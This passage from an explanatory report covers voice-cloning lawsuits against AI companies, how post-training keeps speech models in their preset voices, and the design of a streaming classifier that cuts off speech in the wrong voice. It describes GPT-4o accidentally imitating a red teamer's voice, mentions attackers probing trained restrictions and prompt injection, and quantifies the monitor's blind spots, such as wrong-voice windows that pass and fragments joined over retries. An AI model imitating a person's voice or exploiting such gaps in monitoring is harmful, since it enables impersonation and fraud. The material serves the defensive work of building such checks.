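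Greene sued in a California court in January 2026. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his complaint was really about copied recordings, which would make it a copyright matter. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in July and sent the case back to the state court. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he found that Greene's claims concern the voice that comes out of the product, with any copying merely a means of producing it. He described the claims as just like those in *Midler*, but with AI in place of a voice actor.

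Google then filed a demurrer asking the state court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims would fail in law even if the alleged facts were true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the judge overruled the demurrer, so Google has to answer the claims. As of that late-October report, no court had decided whether the voice imitates Greene.

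Greene's claim under California's publicity statute requires showing that Google knowingly used his voice. Vondran (2026), in *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*, expects the parties to seek evidence of what Google told its actor, whether developers mentioned Greene or NPR, whether test listeners said whom the voice resembled, and what Google did after he objected. A developer with good casting records could answer such questions quickly, but without them it may find it very hard to prove that it never intended to imitate someone's voice.

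The actors can also sue. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, which sells artificial voices and was one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test. Lovo's staff hired them through the freelance site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. According to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025), the staff used pseudonyms and repeatedly assured the actors that the recordings were for internal, academic or test purposes. The actors later found Lovo selling clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

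On 10 July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that trademark law protects signs of where a product comes from, whereas here the voices were the product. Oetken let one copyright claim proceed, along with the claims for breach of contract and those under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the contract claims survived because messages on Fiverr supported the allegation that Lovo went beyond what the actors had agreed to. The ruling decided only whether the claims could continue, but it shows that a casual promise about "internal use" can lead to legal claims years later.

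Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is more specific. It protects both a person's actual voice and simulations of it, which would seem to include a sound-alike preset. It also allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce an identifiable person's voice, if they know that the person has not authorised it. The maker of a conversational assistant with licensed presets has a good argument that its primary function is something else, but the maker of an app that advertised celebrity voices without permission would not.

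The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Its sponsors reintroduced it in Congress in April 2025, after an earlier version failed to pass. In August 2026 Vondran still described digital-replica legislation as emerging. A developer choosing voices for the whole American market therefore has to plan around the stricter state laws.

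Agreements with the nine actors do not cover the other voices in the training data, so they would not help a developer facing a claim over those voices. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta over the alleged use of their voices to develop AI. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that both companies asked federal judges to dismiss the cases.

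### A test for a candidate voice

These disputes suggest that a developer should approve a voice only after documenting consent, checking whether people could mistake the voice for someone else's, and working out how to withdraw it.

The consent file should contain the signed contract, the instructions the actor received, the original audition, and a record of the demonstration given before the actor agreed. The contract should say which products and models may use the voice, whether the developer may alter it, and when the permission ends. It should also let an independent person check the actor's identity in a dispute. Because OpenAI protected its actress's privacy, the public had to rely on an anonymous agent and a newspaper's description of recordings they couldn't hear.

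The resemblance search should rely on listeners' judgment, because the Sky comparison showed that a rule against sounding like anyone famous would be useless. Software can produce a shortlist, but the developer should then ask listeners an open question, such as "Does this remind you of anyone?" The voice is probably safe if a few hundred people give scattered answers, but if many independently give the same name, the developer should choose another actor or change the delivery. Listeners should hear the finished product in conversation, since Greene's complaint is about cadence and mannerisms as well as tone. The developer should repeat the test for each new model.

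A developer whose search finds a strong resemblance and who launches anyway has created evidence that it knew. This is a reason to act on the results, though a cautious lawyer might see it as a reason not to search. Even without a search, the developer will probably learn of the resemblance when the person concerned complains.

A preset voice's resemblance to a celebrity is more serious if the celebrity has refused to take part. If OpenAI had run a listening test on Sky and listeners had named Johansson among several others, the result might have worried nobody before her refusal but would have meant much more after it. OpenAI had about a week between her refusal and the launch, enough time to play the five voices to some listeners and, if necessary, hold one back. A company that a celebrity has turned down should routinely take these steps and keep the celebrity's films out of its publicity.

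The withdrawal plan should name who can suspend a voice, how quickly, and which voice users will get instead. OpenAI suspended a voice within four days of opening talks with Johansson's team, and it had four other voices to offer. When a complaint is credible, it is usually right to pause the voice before investigating, though Parry's objection is a good reason to set a standard for restoring it too. The contract should protect the actor while the voice is suspended. Otherwise, OpenAI's promise to pay for as long as it uses a voice could leave an actor without income because of someone else's complaint.

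A model trained to speak with a voice can still produce it after the developer removes that voice from the menu. The developer also has to block the voice in every deployment channel and leave it out of the next round of training.

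## Keeping the model to the chosen voice through training and the interface

Once a developer has a voice it may use, it has to make the model speak in that voice and keep to it throughout a conversation with someone who sounds different, sometimes for an hour. Two layers help with this before the output check. Post-training, the later stage in which a developer shows a general model how to behave, makes the chosen voice the model's usual one, and the interface limits what callers can ask for.

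### What the training examples teach

OpenAI first trained GPT-4o on a broad mix of text, images, audio and video, including material from the public web. Training on many speakers does not give a model a single fixed voice. At that stage, GPT-4o could probably continue a recording in whatever voice was likely given the preceding audio, as VALL-E does.

OpenAI filters its training data, but it finds that most of the effective mitigation happens later, because filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context, such as voice cloning. An assistant has to understand people with many different voices, and the recordings that teach it to understand them also show it how they sound.

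All of GPT-4o's post-training audio paired a voice sample in the system message with an ideal answer in that voice. The model predicts the ideal answer one small piece of sound at a time, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct piece more probable. Because the probabilities sum to one, the alternatives as a group become less probable, including the same word in the user's voice. The user's voice varies between examples, but the answer always matches the sample, so the model predicts best if it takes the subject from the user and the voice from the system message. OpenAI used a diverse set of user voices in post-training to serve people with different voices equally well, and this variety should also have taught the model not to base its voice on the user's.

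It helps to separate the choice of a voice from the skill of producing it. If c is everything the model has received so far and v is a possible speaker, the probability of a stretch of speech a is

p(a | c) = Σᵥ p(v | c) · p(a | v, c)

where p(v | c) is the probability that the answer will be in v's voice, and p(a | v, c) is the probability of those exact sounds in that voice. A network need not compute the two separately, so the formula describes its behaviour and leaves its internal workings open. Post-training moves p(v | c) towards the speaker in the system message and away from the user. It gives the model no reason to get worse at the second part. If anything, the model gets more practice at reproducing a voice from a sample.

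Training makes the model rarely copy the user's voice, but the model can still do so. The training examples cover only the situations OpenAI thought to include, and the model's learned preference for the chosen voice may be weaker in conversations unlike any of them. Attackers can search for such conversations with hostile prompts or unusual audio, as they do with other trained restrictions.

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-4o kept to its voice before and after post-training, but it has published such figures for a related behaviour. After OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify a speaker by voice, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. This shows that post-training on voice behaviour can work very well without eliminating failures. However, the test measured responses to requests, so it can't be used to predict how often the model will accidentally switch to another voice.

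### The "No!" recording

OpenAI published a recording of one accidental voice change. GPT-4o bursts out "No!" while talking with a red teamer, then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes a sudden shift mid-answer from a male voice to a copy of the user's.

OpenAI calls such cases rare but doesn't say how many it saw or which version of the model made the recording. Its outside testers worked with several versions between March and June 2024, starting with early ones still in development, so the clip can't show how often the released model did this.

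OpenAI offers a partial explanation in a footnote to the web version of the system card. It found a correlation between some of the cases and short, often inaudible messages from the user, which people produce by accident when they cough or use the model hands-free in a noisy place such as a car. OpenAI adds that real-time audio involves more turns than a text chat, and that those turns are more often cut off or malformed. It does not claim that short messages account for the "No!" recording, or explain how a nearly empty message leads to the wrong voice.

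The PDF version of OpenAI's system card lacks this footnote, which may be why heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* states that the company gave no reason. The article repeats a suspicion from the technology site Ars Technica that background noise was the cause. Birdsong or traffic could then affect the model somewhat like a prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in the input override the developer's. The comparison fits in that something overrode the voice set in the system message, but there is no sign that anyone planted an instruction. In the footnote, OpenAI points to turns with hardly any speech and lists noise as one reason people produce them.

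These models generate speech by continuing earlier audio, which suggests a simpler mechanism, though this is an inference. After half a sentence from the user, the most likely continuation is often the other half. If a turn contains almost no speech or breaks off abruptly, the model may misidentify whose turn it is and predict the rest of the user's sentence in the user's voice. Text models sometimes make the same mistake and write the user's next message. According to OpenAI's caption, GPT-4o continued the sentence after its outburst, which is consistent with this explanation, but the full conversation would be needed to tell whose sentence it was.

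A developer investigating such a case should therefore read the transcript as well as listen to the voice. If the model took over the user's turn, it needs training examples in which it waits after a user breaks off. If it gave its own answer in the wrong voice, it needs examples in which the preset voice responds to coughs and fragments.

OpenAI's later advice to developers deals with the same triggers. Voice models tend to respond to whatever they hear. For gpt-realtime-2, one of the speech models it sells to developers, OpenAI recommends adding a tool that lets the model end its turn without replying when the latest audio is silence, background noise or speech meant for somebody else. OpenAI presents the tool as a way to avoid pointless remarks and doesn't mention voice imitation, but ending the turn silently also prevents the model from responding to such audio in the wrong voice.

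### Drift, with and without a user to copy

A voice can also change gradually over a conversation without turning into the user's. Researchers measure this with speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise how a voice sounds. For two embeddings x and y, the usual measure is the cosine similarity,

s(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. Scores from different embedding models, or against different reference recordings, aren't comparable, so the useful figure is the change within one study.

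NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes a full-duplex system whose speech generator receives only the reply text, some timing signals and a three-second sample of the voice to use. As in a cascaded system, the generator has no access to the user's voice and cannot copy it, but it runs through the whole conversation without a reset. For speakers who were not in the training data, similarity to the intended speaker fell from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in the fourth, compared with a drop of only 0.785 to 0.778 for speakers who were.

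The speech stayed clear. For the unfamiliar speakers, the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, and an automatic rating of sound quality barely changed. A developer who monitored only clarity and quality would have missed the drift.

NVIDIA's researchers attribute the change mainly to setting an unfamiliar voice from a sample, since the voices used in training stayed consistent. One plausible reason is that each turn adds more of the model's own slightly inaccurate speech to the context, while the sample remains three seconds long. With a familiar voice, the weights also help keep it consistent. This supports training a model on its approved voices, as OpenAI did, rather than relying on a sample alone. The evidence is limited because the conversations lasted only four turns and the researchers tested the speech generator separately from the rest of the system.

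Moshi hears the user, and its developers trained it to speak in a single voice. To check this, Défossez and colleagues compared later segments of its speech with the opening segment from each speaker. Moshi sounded closer to the other speaker in 1.3% of segments, and this share did not grow as conversations went on. This suggests that Moshi does not drift toward imitating the user, but the test only measured which of the two voices was nearer, so Moshi's voice could have moved some way from its starting point and still passed.

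Google acknowledges similar problems in a product, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech while people are talking. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the voice may shift after a long pause, or that the system may get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Google doesn't report how often either happens. Keeping voices consistent is probably harder in translation than in conversation, because the system apparently has to change voices when the speaker changes. Still, any developer of a voice product could usefully test long pauses, which resemble the near-silent turns in OpenAI's footnote.

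Retraining can also make a stable voice less consistent. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses one component to write the reply and another, called the Talker, to speak it. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, put the same English questions to the model as text and as speech. The original model's preset voice Aiden was about equally consistent in both cases, with a similarity of 0.993 for text questions and 0.994 for spoken ones.

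Chen then trained a small set of added weights on about 23 minutes of speech from each of two new speakers, one Chinese and one English. The retrained model used the new voices correctly for text questions and spoken Chinese questions. It answered spoken English questions in the Chinese speaker's voice, and the English voice's similarity to its own earlier answers fell from 0.995 to 0.81. Chen calls this drift, but each conversation had only one question, so the voice changed with the type of input, not over time.

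The probable cause is that the training data had only one speaker per language, so the model could predict the voice from the language and had little need to use the voice the caller had requested. This doesn't explain why spoken English should bring out the Chinese speaker, but Chen's further experiments support the idea. Training for two or four times as long didn't help, but training on two women and two men in each language did, with similarities to the speakers' real recordings of 0.983 for spoken questions and 0.989 for text. When Chen halved the amount of training per speaker, both English women's voices changed into a Chinese woman's again, while the men's didn't change.

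A developer with several presets could make the same mistake. If one preset answers only English questions in the training examples, the model may learn to use that voice for English, and the voice setting will have less effect than the developer expects. The training examples should pair each voice with every language and kind of input that its users will bring.

As another side effect of Chen's training, the retrained model produced one of the new speakers' voices when asked for Chelsie or Aiden, two of its original presets. This happened because the added weights changed parts of the Talker that all its voices share.

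### Choosing a voice by name

Developers who connect through OpenAI's API also choose a voice by sending its name as a setting. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* lists 21 voices added for developers, including Quartz, an English voice with an Australian accent, and Noeul, a Korean one. It labels 17 of them "natural" and four "generated", so OpenAI apparently no longer bases every preset on a real speaker.

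The server rejects voice names it doesn't recognise. In the forum thread *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents*, a developer using Microsoft's Azure service entered the nonsense name "sdsdf" and got an error listing the eight names the service would accept. A request for Marin, a real OpenAI voice, returned a different error, with the message that the voice was not available to the developer's organisation. The server therefore checks both that a voice exists and that the account may use it. A permission check like this also lets a company sell a custom voice to one customer without making it available to others.

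With GPT-Live, the developer sets the voice when the session starts and has to begin a new session to change it. The older Realtime API let developers change the voice until the model first spoke. A developer in *Best way to connect to open-ai realtime* describes losing the whole prompt when the server refused a late voice change, apparently because the model had started talking before the settings arrived. Fixing the voice at the start avoids this timing problem. It also keeps the session history from containing the model's speech in two voices, and lets the output check compare all of the model's speech with a single voice.

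The limits on conversation history matter more for preventing cloning. If developers could upload audio as GPT-Live's earlier replies, they might try to set a new voice the way PersonaPlex does, by putting a voice sample where the model's own past speech would go. OpenAI accepts only text as uploaded history, up to 128 messages. Developers can also continue from a stored voice session, but the new session keeps the original voice, and the stored audio comes from a real conversation with GPT-Live.

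Anyone can still play a recording of another person into the microphone, and the interface can't prevent this because the product has to accept its users' speech. The restriction again depends on training here. The model receives the recording as the user's speech, which it has been post-trained not to copy.

OpenAI's handling of long conversations may also limit drift. When a GPT-Live session has used more than 90% of its 128,000-token memory, OpenAI replaces the running voice model with a new one. The new model gets the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, which include recent messages and usually a summary of older ones. If that history is text, which OpenAI doesn't specify, the replacement should remove any drift carried by the old audio. But drift could start long before the replacement. NVIDIA measured it by the fourth turn, while OpenAI says a memory of this size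 holds one to two hours of dense conversation in gpt-realtime-2.

None of these controls checks the output audio. In the forum post *Voice setting not applied consistently despite correct session.update sequence*, a developer using gpt-realtime-mini reports that the API confirmed the Marin voice at every step, yet some answers came in a male voice. This is one person's unconfirmed report, and the developer thought the male voice was probably another preset, which would make it a nuisance rather than impersonation. As with Chen's overwritten presets, though, the correct setting did not guarantee the correct voice.

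### What instructions can still change

Even with a fixed voice, developers can shape GPT-Live's tone, pace and conversational style through the system prompt. In its prompting guide, OpenAI suggests choosing the voice first and then describing its character and delivery, such as a whisper. Its examples for an earlier model include a customer service agent who speaks Quebec French and an excitable game-show host. In another, the model sounds happy at the start of an answer, sad halfway through and very angry by the end.

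OpenAI tells developers that instructions can steer a voice's accent, pacing and delivery but can't fully replace its design, and it directs customers who need a consistent brand voice to custom voices. Vague instructions such as "Sound Australian" may make the accent drift or the model switch languages, so OpenAI recommends asking for a light Australian accent and telling the model to keep it stable from the first word to the last.

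It is harder to decide when a style becomes an imitation of a real person. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live doesn't define impersonation or give examples of it. The preset voice supplies most of the timbre, but people also recognise speakers by their accent, rhythm and favourite phrases.

A model can easily learn to refuse an instruction that names a celebrity, but a list of the celebrity's traits is much harder to refuse because each trait is a reasonable request on its own. For example, many people have a slow, low voice with long pauses, but adding a particular regional accent, a habitual laugh and a catchphrase may narrow the description to one person.

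The best check is probably to repeat the listening test used for candidate presets on speech that users can prompt the preset to produce, without showing listeners the prompts. A developer can't test every prompt, but it can test requests for the public figures users ask for most often, with and without naming them.

Whether an imitation does harm also depends on how people use it. An exaggerated impression of a politician in an assistant's familiar voice is unlikely to fool anyone. A restrained impression used in a phone call to ask for money or give false voting instructions might fool some listeners, even if the timbre is only roughly right.

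A developer could avoid the problem by forbidding whole styles. During the limited first release of Advanced Voice Mode, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o not to sing at all, as a copyright precaution. A ban on accents would be just as simple but would block far more legitimate uses, since language tutors and businesses outside the United States have ordinary reasons to want accents. A better policy is to allow accents and invented characters but refuse requests to sound like a particular living person, even though this will block some harmless parody. The output check may be little help with the requests that get through, because an imitation built from accent and rhythm still uses the approved voice.

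## Checking the voice of the output while it is spoken

Training and interface rules make a wrong voice less likely, but they can't stop one that has already begun. The output check is meant to do that. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes a streaming classifier that checks the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. The card does not specify the classifier's architecture, how much audio it needs, or how quickly it reacts.

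The card also describes the check as detecting any voice outside the approved list. That would be a weaker test, because a wrong voice could pass by resembling any of the nine presets, and a switch from one preset to another would also pass. OpenAI probably uses the stricter version, since its internal tests counted other presets as deviations.

The method below is the standard one in speaker verification, the field that works out whether two recordings come from the same person. A developer could use it to build a working check, whether or not OpenAI did.

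### Turning speech into a score

An encoder, a neural network, turns a clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a voice. The typical encoder used in *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) measures the energy in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds and condenses the whole clip into 256 numbers. Engineers train such a network to identify which of thousands of speakers is talking in each clip. This requires it to give clips of one person similar embeddings and clips of different people dissimilar ones, and it also does so for people who weren't in the training set.

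To check a preset voice, a developer would then take these steps:

1. Before launch, run many clips of the preset through the encoder and average their embeddings into one reference, r.
2. While the model speaks, cut its audio into short overlapping windows, for example the latest two seconds, taken every half second.
3. Compute an embedding eₖ for each window k.
4. Compare it with the reference by cosine similarity, sₖ = (eₖ · r) / (‖eₖ‖ ‖r‖).
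5. Count a mismatch if sₖ is below a threshold τ, and stop the audio after a set number of mismatches in a row.

The check should measure its windows in seconds of speech rather than elapsed time, because a full-duplex model is silent for much of a conversation and an embedding of silence contains no information about the speaker. If the model only says "mhmm" now and then, the check has to combine several of these sounds to get enough speech to assess the voice.

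This method is suitable for catching gradual drift because its reference never changes. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each segment of a recording with the one next to it. That approach works without a sample of the correct voice, but a slow enough change could pass every comparison because neighbouring segments would still sound alike. A developer with preset voices has the correct voice on file, so it doesn't need to take that risk.

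### Setting the threshold

A low threshold lets some wrong voices through, and a high one stops the approved voice by mistake. Let P_m(τ) be the share of wrong-voice windows that pass and P_f(τ) the share of approved-voice windows that fail. As τ rises, P_m falls and P_f climbs, and the value at which they meet is the equal error rate. (Papers on speaker verification use "miss" for rejecting the right speaker, which in an output check is a false alarm, so their figures need careful reading.)

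The equal error rate is useful for comparing encoders, but the threshold that produces it would be a poor setting for a product. At an equal error rate of 2%, one in 50 windows of an approved voice would fail the check. With two-second windows placed end to end, this would cause a false alarm every 100 seconds of speech on average.

A better threshold takes account of how often the voice goes wrong and what each kind of error costs. If π is the share of windows in a wrong voice, and C_m and C_f are the costs of a missed window and a false alarm, the developer should choose τ to minimise

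C_m · π · P_m(τ) + C_f · (1 − π) · P_f(τ)

*OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) ranks encoders by equal error rate but also reports a cost of this kind for each. It sets the two costs equal and assumes that the speaker is the right one in only 5% of comparisons. In an output check, nearly every window is in the right voice, so the encoder with the lowest reported cost may not be the best one for this job.

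To illustrate how far apart the two settings can be, suppose that scores for the approved voice and for wrong voices follow bell curves with the same spread. An encoder with an equal error rate of 1.62%, about the best published result for two-second clips, would separate the two averages by about 4.3 standard deviations. To get one false alarm in 10,000 windows, the developer must set the threshold 3.7 standard deviations below the approved voice's average, only about 0.6 above the wrong voices' average. About 29% of wrong-voice windows would then pass. With half-second clips and an equal error rate of 11.25%, about 90% would. A check tuned to one known voice in clean audio may do better, and a wrong voice that passes in one window can still fail in the next.

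Developers also can't copy a threshold from another system, because the same threshold can give very different results with different encoders. *SpeakerSleuth* (Lee, Pyo and colleagues, 2026) compared five turns from each of 606 dialogues with a reference recording and flagged the dialogue if any turn scored below 0.4. With ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used encoder, only 8.5% of the consistent dialogues passed, though the check caught about 95% of those in which the researchers had changed the voice of one turn. With WavLM, 79.3% of the consistent dialogues passed, but the check missed about two-thirds of the changes.

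Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with a fixed threshold of 0.90. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes caught, was between 57% and 62% depending on the embedding. Half of their 128 test recordings contained a speaker change, so raising the alarm on every recording would have scored 67%. The threshold was probably just wrong for those embeddings, because even the lower of the two similarity scores in the example they give for their prompts is 0.987.

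The encoders in Lee and colleagues' study were much better at relative judgments. Given three versions of a turn, ECAPA-TDNN correctly identified the one closest to the reference 91% of the time and WavLM 83%. A developer could use this ability to detect unintended imitation by comparing each window with both the preset and the user's voice, and raising an alarm if the user's is closer. Moshi's developers measured imitation in much the same way after the fact. The method would miss a switch to a third voice, so it could only supplement the fixed threshold. It would also require a voiceprint of every user, which is a serious intrusion on privacy to guard against a rare fault.

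### Why the right voice can score badly

Embeddings are meant to capture who is speaking, but they are also affected by what the person says and how they say it. These effects mostly average out over a long recording, but not in a short window, because a second of speech may contain only a few vowels. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FineSpeaker* that identity then becomes hard to separate from the particular sounds.

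Cutting a recording into short pieces lowers its similarity scores. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (Ozkose, Kahraman and Haznedaroglu, 2026) tested several speech generators on one Turkish speaker's voice. Long sentences from one generator, CosyVoice, had an average similarity of 0.900 to the real speaker, but the average was 0.853 in two-second chunks. Real recordings scored 0.917 for long sentences and 0.827 for short ones, so at least part of the drop comes from the encoder rather than a change of voice. A developer who set the threshold at 0.85 after testing whole sentences would often stop the genuine speaker. The developer needs to set the threshold using windows of the same length as those in the live check.

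Emotion has a large effect too. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average equal error rate of 8.3% when both recordings were neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when the reference was neutral and the test speech fearful. The rates are high partly because five of the 12 encoders weren't trained to tell speakers apart, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the trials were properly matched. The increase with emotion is still a warning for products like OpenAI's, which let developers prompt a preset voice to show strong emotion.

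A change of language can be just as disruptive. Hosseini-Kivanani's encoder had an equal error rate of 0.75% in the easiest combination of languages, but 5.18% when the true speaker switched language between recordings and the impostors did not. The harder case resembles a preset that has an English reference but answers in Spanish.

This is probably because a bilingual person's embedding shifts when they change language. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, compared each speaker's average embedding in Spanish with their average in a second language. The two averages were 0.785 apart for Portuguese but only 0.425 for Galician, which sounds more like Spanish. They concluded that language mismatch causes most of the loss in accuracy, although they deliberately chose an encoder known to depend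 heavily on language.

Hosseini-Kivanani corrected for these shifts by collecting the differences between the same speakers' embeddings in different languages, finding the 30 main directions in which they moved, and removing those directions from every embedding. If the columns of a matrix V are the 30 directions, the corrected embedding is

e′ = (I − VVᵀ) e

This lowered the equal error rate from 2.70% to 2.18%. On 38 languages the system had not seen, the rate was still 8.40%. The correction relies on different people's embeddings moving in similar directions. Buitrago and Hernando found that this was partly true for Spanish and Portuguese but hardly true for Spanish and Galician.

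A developer of preset voices has a simpler remedy, because it can generate as much speech in the approved voice as it needs. It can make a separate reference for each language and for styles such as whispering or shouting, then compare each window with the relevant one. But if the check accepts a match with any reference, each one added gives a wrong voice another chance to pass. OpenAI reports slightly lower precision for GPT-4o's voice classifier in languages other than English, and acknowledges that the model's moderation may cut off more conversations than necessary in those languages. One cause could be that embeddings shift with the language spoken.

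Noise should matter less here than in ordinary speaker verification, because an output check can take the digital audio straight from the model, before a phone line compresses it or a loudspeaker plays it into a room. *Evaluating Deep Speaker Embedding Robustness to Domain, Sampling Rate, and Codec Variations* (Ferro Filho, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that distant microphones, noise and music made all four encoders tested less accurate. Shangguan and colleagues found equal error rates of 6.5% and 23.5% on noisy, echoing recordings for two encoders of the same design with different training data.

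The model can still add noise of its own. OpenAI says GPT-4o may generate background noises and sound effects. Developers should therefore test difficult conditions together as well as separately. In Kamel and colleagues' experiments with emotion and noise, the error for encoders trained on speakers was on average within one percentage point of the error predicted by adding the separate effects, but in individual cases it was up to 14 points higher than predicted.

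### How much of the wrong voice gets out

The check can detect a wrong voice only after receiving some audio in that voice. For example, suppose the system scores two-second windows every half second, and a window counts as a mismatch once more than half of it is in the wrong voice. The system waits for two mismatches in a row to avoid stopping on a single odd score.

After the voice changes, a window can fail only once more than one second of the new voice has accumulated. The next scoring point is up to half a second later, and the second mismatch takes another half second. The model therefore generates between 1.5 and 2 seconds of the wrong voice before the cut, or roughly four or five words at an ordinary speaking pace. Computing the embeddings adds to this delay.

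With a shorter window, the check reacts sooner but makes more errors. The table below uses the same rules and scales the scoring interval with the window. The error rates come from Yin and colleagues' tests of two encoders on interviews and other recordings of celebrities.

| Window | Scored every | Wrong voice generated before the cut | Equal error rate, ReDimNet-B4 | Equal error rate, ECAPA-TDNN |
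|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.5 s | 1.5–2 s | 1.62% | 2.88% |
| 1 s | 0.25 s | 0.75–1 s | 4.17% | 7.41% |
| 0.5 s | 0.125 s | 0.375–0.5 s | 11.25% | 18.61% |

On full recordings, the same encoders had error rates of 0.57% and 0.98%. An encoder that Yin and colleagues designed for short speech reduced the error rate at half a second to 9.12%. Error rates can be much higher on other data. Across 18 encoders, Shangguan and colleagues found average error rates of 31.2% at half a second and 4.7% at three seconds on the same family of English recordings, compared with 36.1% and 15.6% on a Chinese collection.

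Training on short clips recovers some of the lost accuracy. *DAME* (2026) compares five seconds of reference speech with one second of test speech, which is close to the conditions of an output check. Duration-aware training reduced the equal error rate from 4.33% to 3.29%. In *Beyond Short Segments* (2026), the equal error rate for one-second clips was 18.4% with a standard system and 10.3% after retraining on short segments. Adding a component that uses an archive of stored embeddings to fill in information missing from a short clip lowered it to 8.3%. *PhiNet* (2026) reports that encoders trained on two-second samples did best on two-second tests, so longer training clips are not a safe default. A developer should choose the window first, then train the encoder to suit it.

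Whether users hear the wrong voice depends on how far generation runs ahead of playback. In a turn-based product, the model can usually produce speech faster than the user listens to it. Suppose it generates at g times playback speed and the check needs D seconds of the wrong voice. If the voice changes t seconds into an answer, the check finishes before playback reaches the change as long as

t ≥ D / (g − 1)

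With g = 3 and D = 2, if the voice changes more than a second into the answer, the system can block the change before the user hears any of it. If the answer starts in the wrong voice, the user hears about two-thirds of a second of that voice. The developer can prevent this by briefly delaying the start of each answer, but the system must then also hold audio whenever the classifier falls behind.

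Full-duplex speech removes most of this time for checking. The model keeps adjusting to what the user is doing, so it can't generate the next three seconds in advance without guessing whether the user will interrupt. Generation and playback run at the same speed (g = 1), so the only way to gain time is to delay everything the model says. Adding a two-second buffer to a system as quick as GPT-4o, which responds in 320 milliseconds on average, would increase the response time to about 2.3 seconds, longer than most people would wait before asking whether anyone was there.

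The buffer would also disrupt the timing that makes full-duplex speech useful. An "mhmm" would arrive two seconds late, probably during another sentence. When the user interrupted, the system would have to discard the buffered audio, and the model's record of what it had said would no longer match what the user had heard. A buffer of a few hundred milliseconds is more practical, but in the two-second example it would keep the user from hearing only a small part of the audio in the wrong voice. In full-duplex products, the check therefore mainly limits how long an imitation can last.

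Limiting a cloned voice to four or five words still has value, because a scammer needs the voice to last through a conversation. The limit is less effective against someone who wants a recording, since they could try many times and join the fragments. Suspending accounts that repeatedly set off the check would slow this down.

### False alarms over a whole call

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one window can become noticeable over a conversation. If each window has probability p of failing by mistake, and a call contains n independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

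1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the false-alarm rate is p = 1/10,000 per window and a call has n = 600 windows, which is 20 minutes of model speech in back-to-back two-second windows. If one false alarm is enough to stop the call, about 5.8% of calls are stopped by mistake. To bring this down to 0.1%, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 600,000 windows. Measuring a rate that low would take millions of windows of speech in the correct voice.

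Scoring every half second produces about 2,400 windows from the same 20 minutes. If the windows were independent, 21% of calls would be wrongly cut off. But they overlap heavily, so their errors tend to occur together, and the true share would be between the earlier figure and 21%.

For the same reason, waiting for two mismatches in a row helps less than it seems to. Neighbouring windows in the example share 1.5 of their two seconds, so a laugh or an odd vowel that spoils one will probably spoil the other. Two false alarms in a row are therefore likelier than the one in 100 million expected if the windows were independent. Requiring the second mismatch to come from a window that doesn't overlap the first would provide fresh evidence, but it would delay the cut by a further 1.5 seconds.

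In practice, errors also cluster by conversation. A user who asks for a whispered bedtime story in Galician may set off the check repeatedly, while most users never do. The average error rate can therefore look acceptable even when the product is nearly unusable for some people.

### Mute, regenerate or end the call

The right threshold depends on what the system does after an alarm, because that determines how much a false alarm disrupts the user. OpenAI chose to end the conversation. This gives the strongest protection because it removes whatever audio or prompt made the model deviate from its preset voice and stops an attacker from continuing. It is also the most disruptive response to a false alarm, and OpenAI treats unnecessary disconnections as a quality and usability problem.

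Muting the model for the rest of its answer means the user misses a sentence or two. The wrong voice may also remain in the model's history, where it could act as a reference sample and make the next answer come out in the wrong voice too. The developer would have to delete that audio from the history, or replace it with text, before letting the model speak again.

Regeneration goes further by discarding the faulty audio and producing the answer again from the last point where the voice was right. If it works, the user notices only a pause. Since encoders are good at picking the closest match from several candidates, the system could generate a few versions and play the best one if it also passed the threshold. Regeneration suits turn-based products better than full-duplex ones, where the conversation may have moved on by the time the new version is ready. A second attempt may also fail in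 the same way, because the cause of the fault is still present.

A more dependable fallback is to keep the words and have a separate text-to-speech model, which never receives the user's audio, read them in the preset voice. The delivery would be flatter for one answer, which is a minor drawback.

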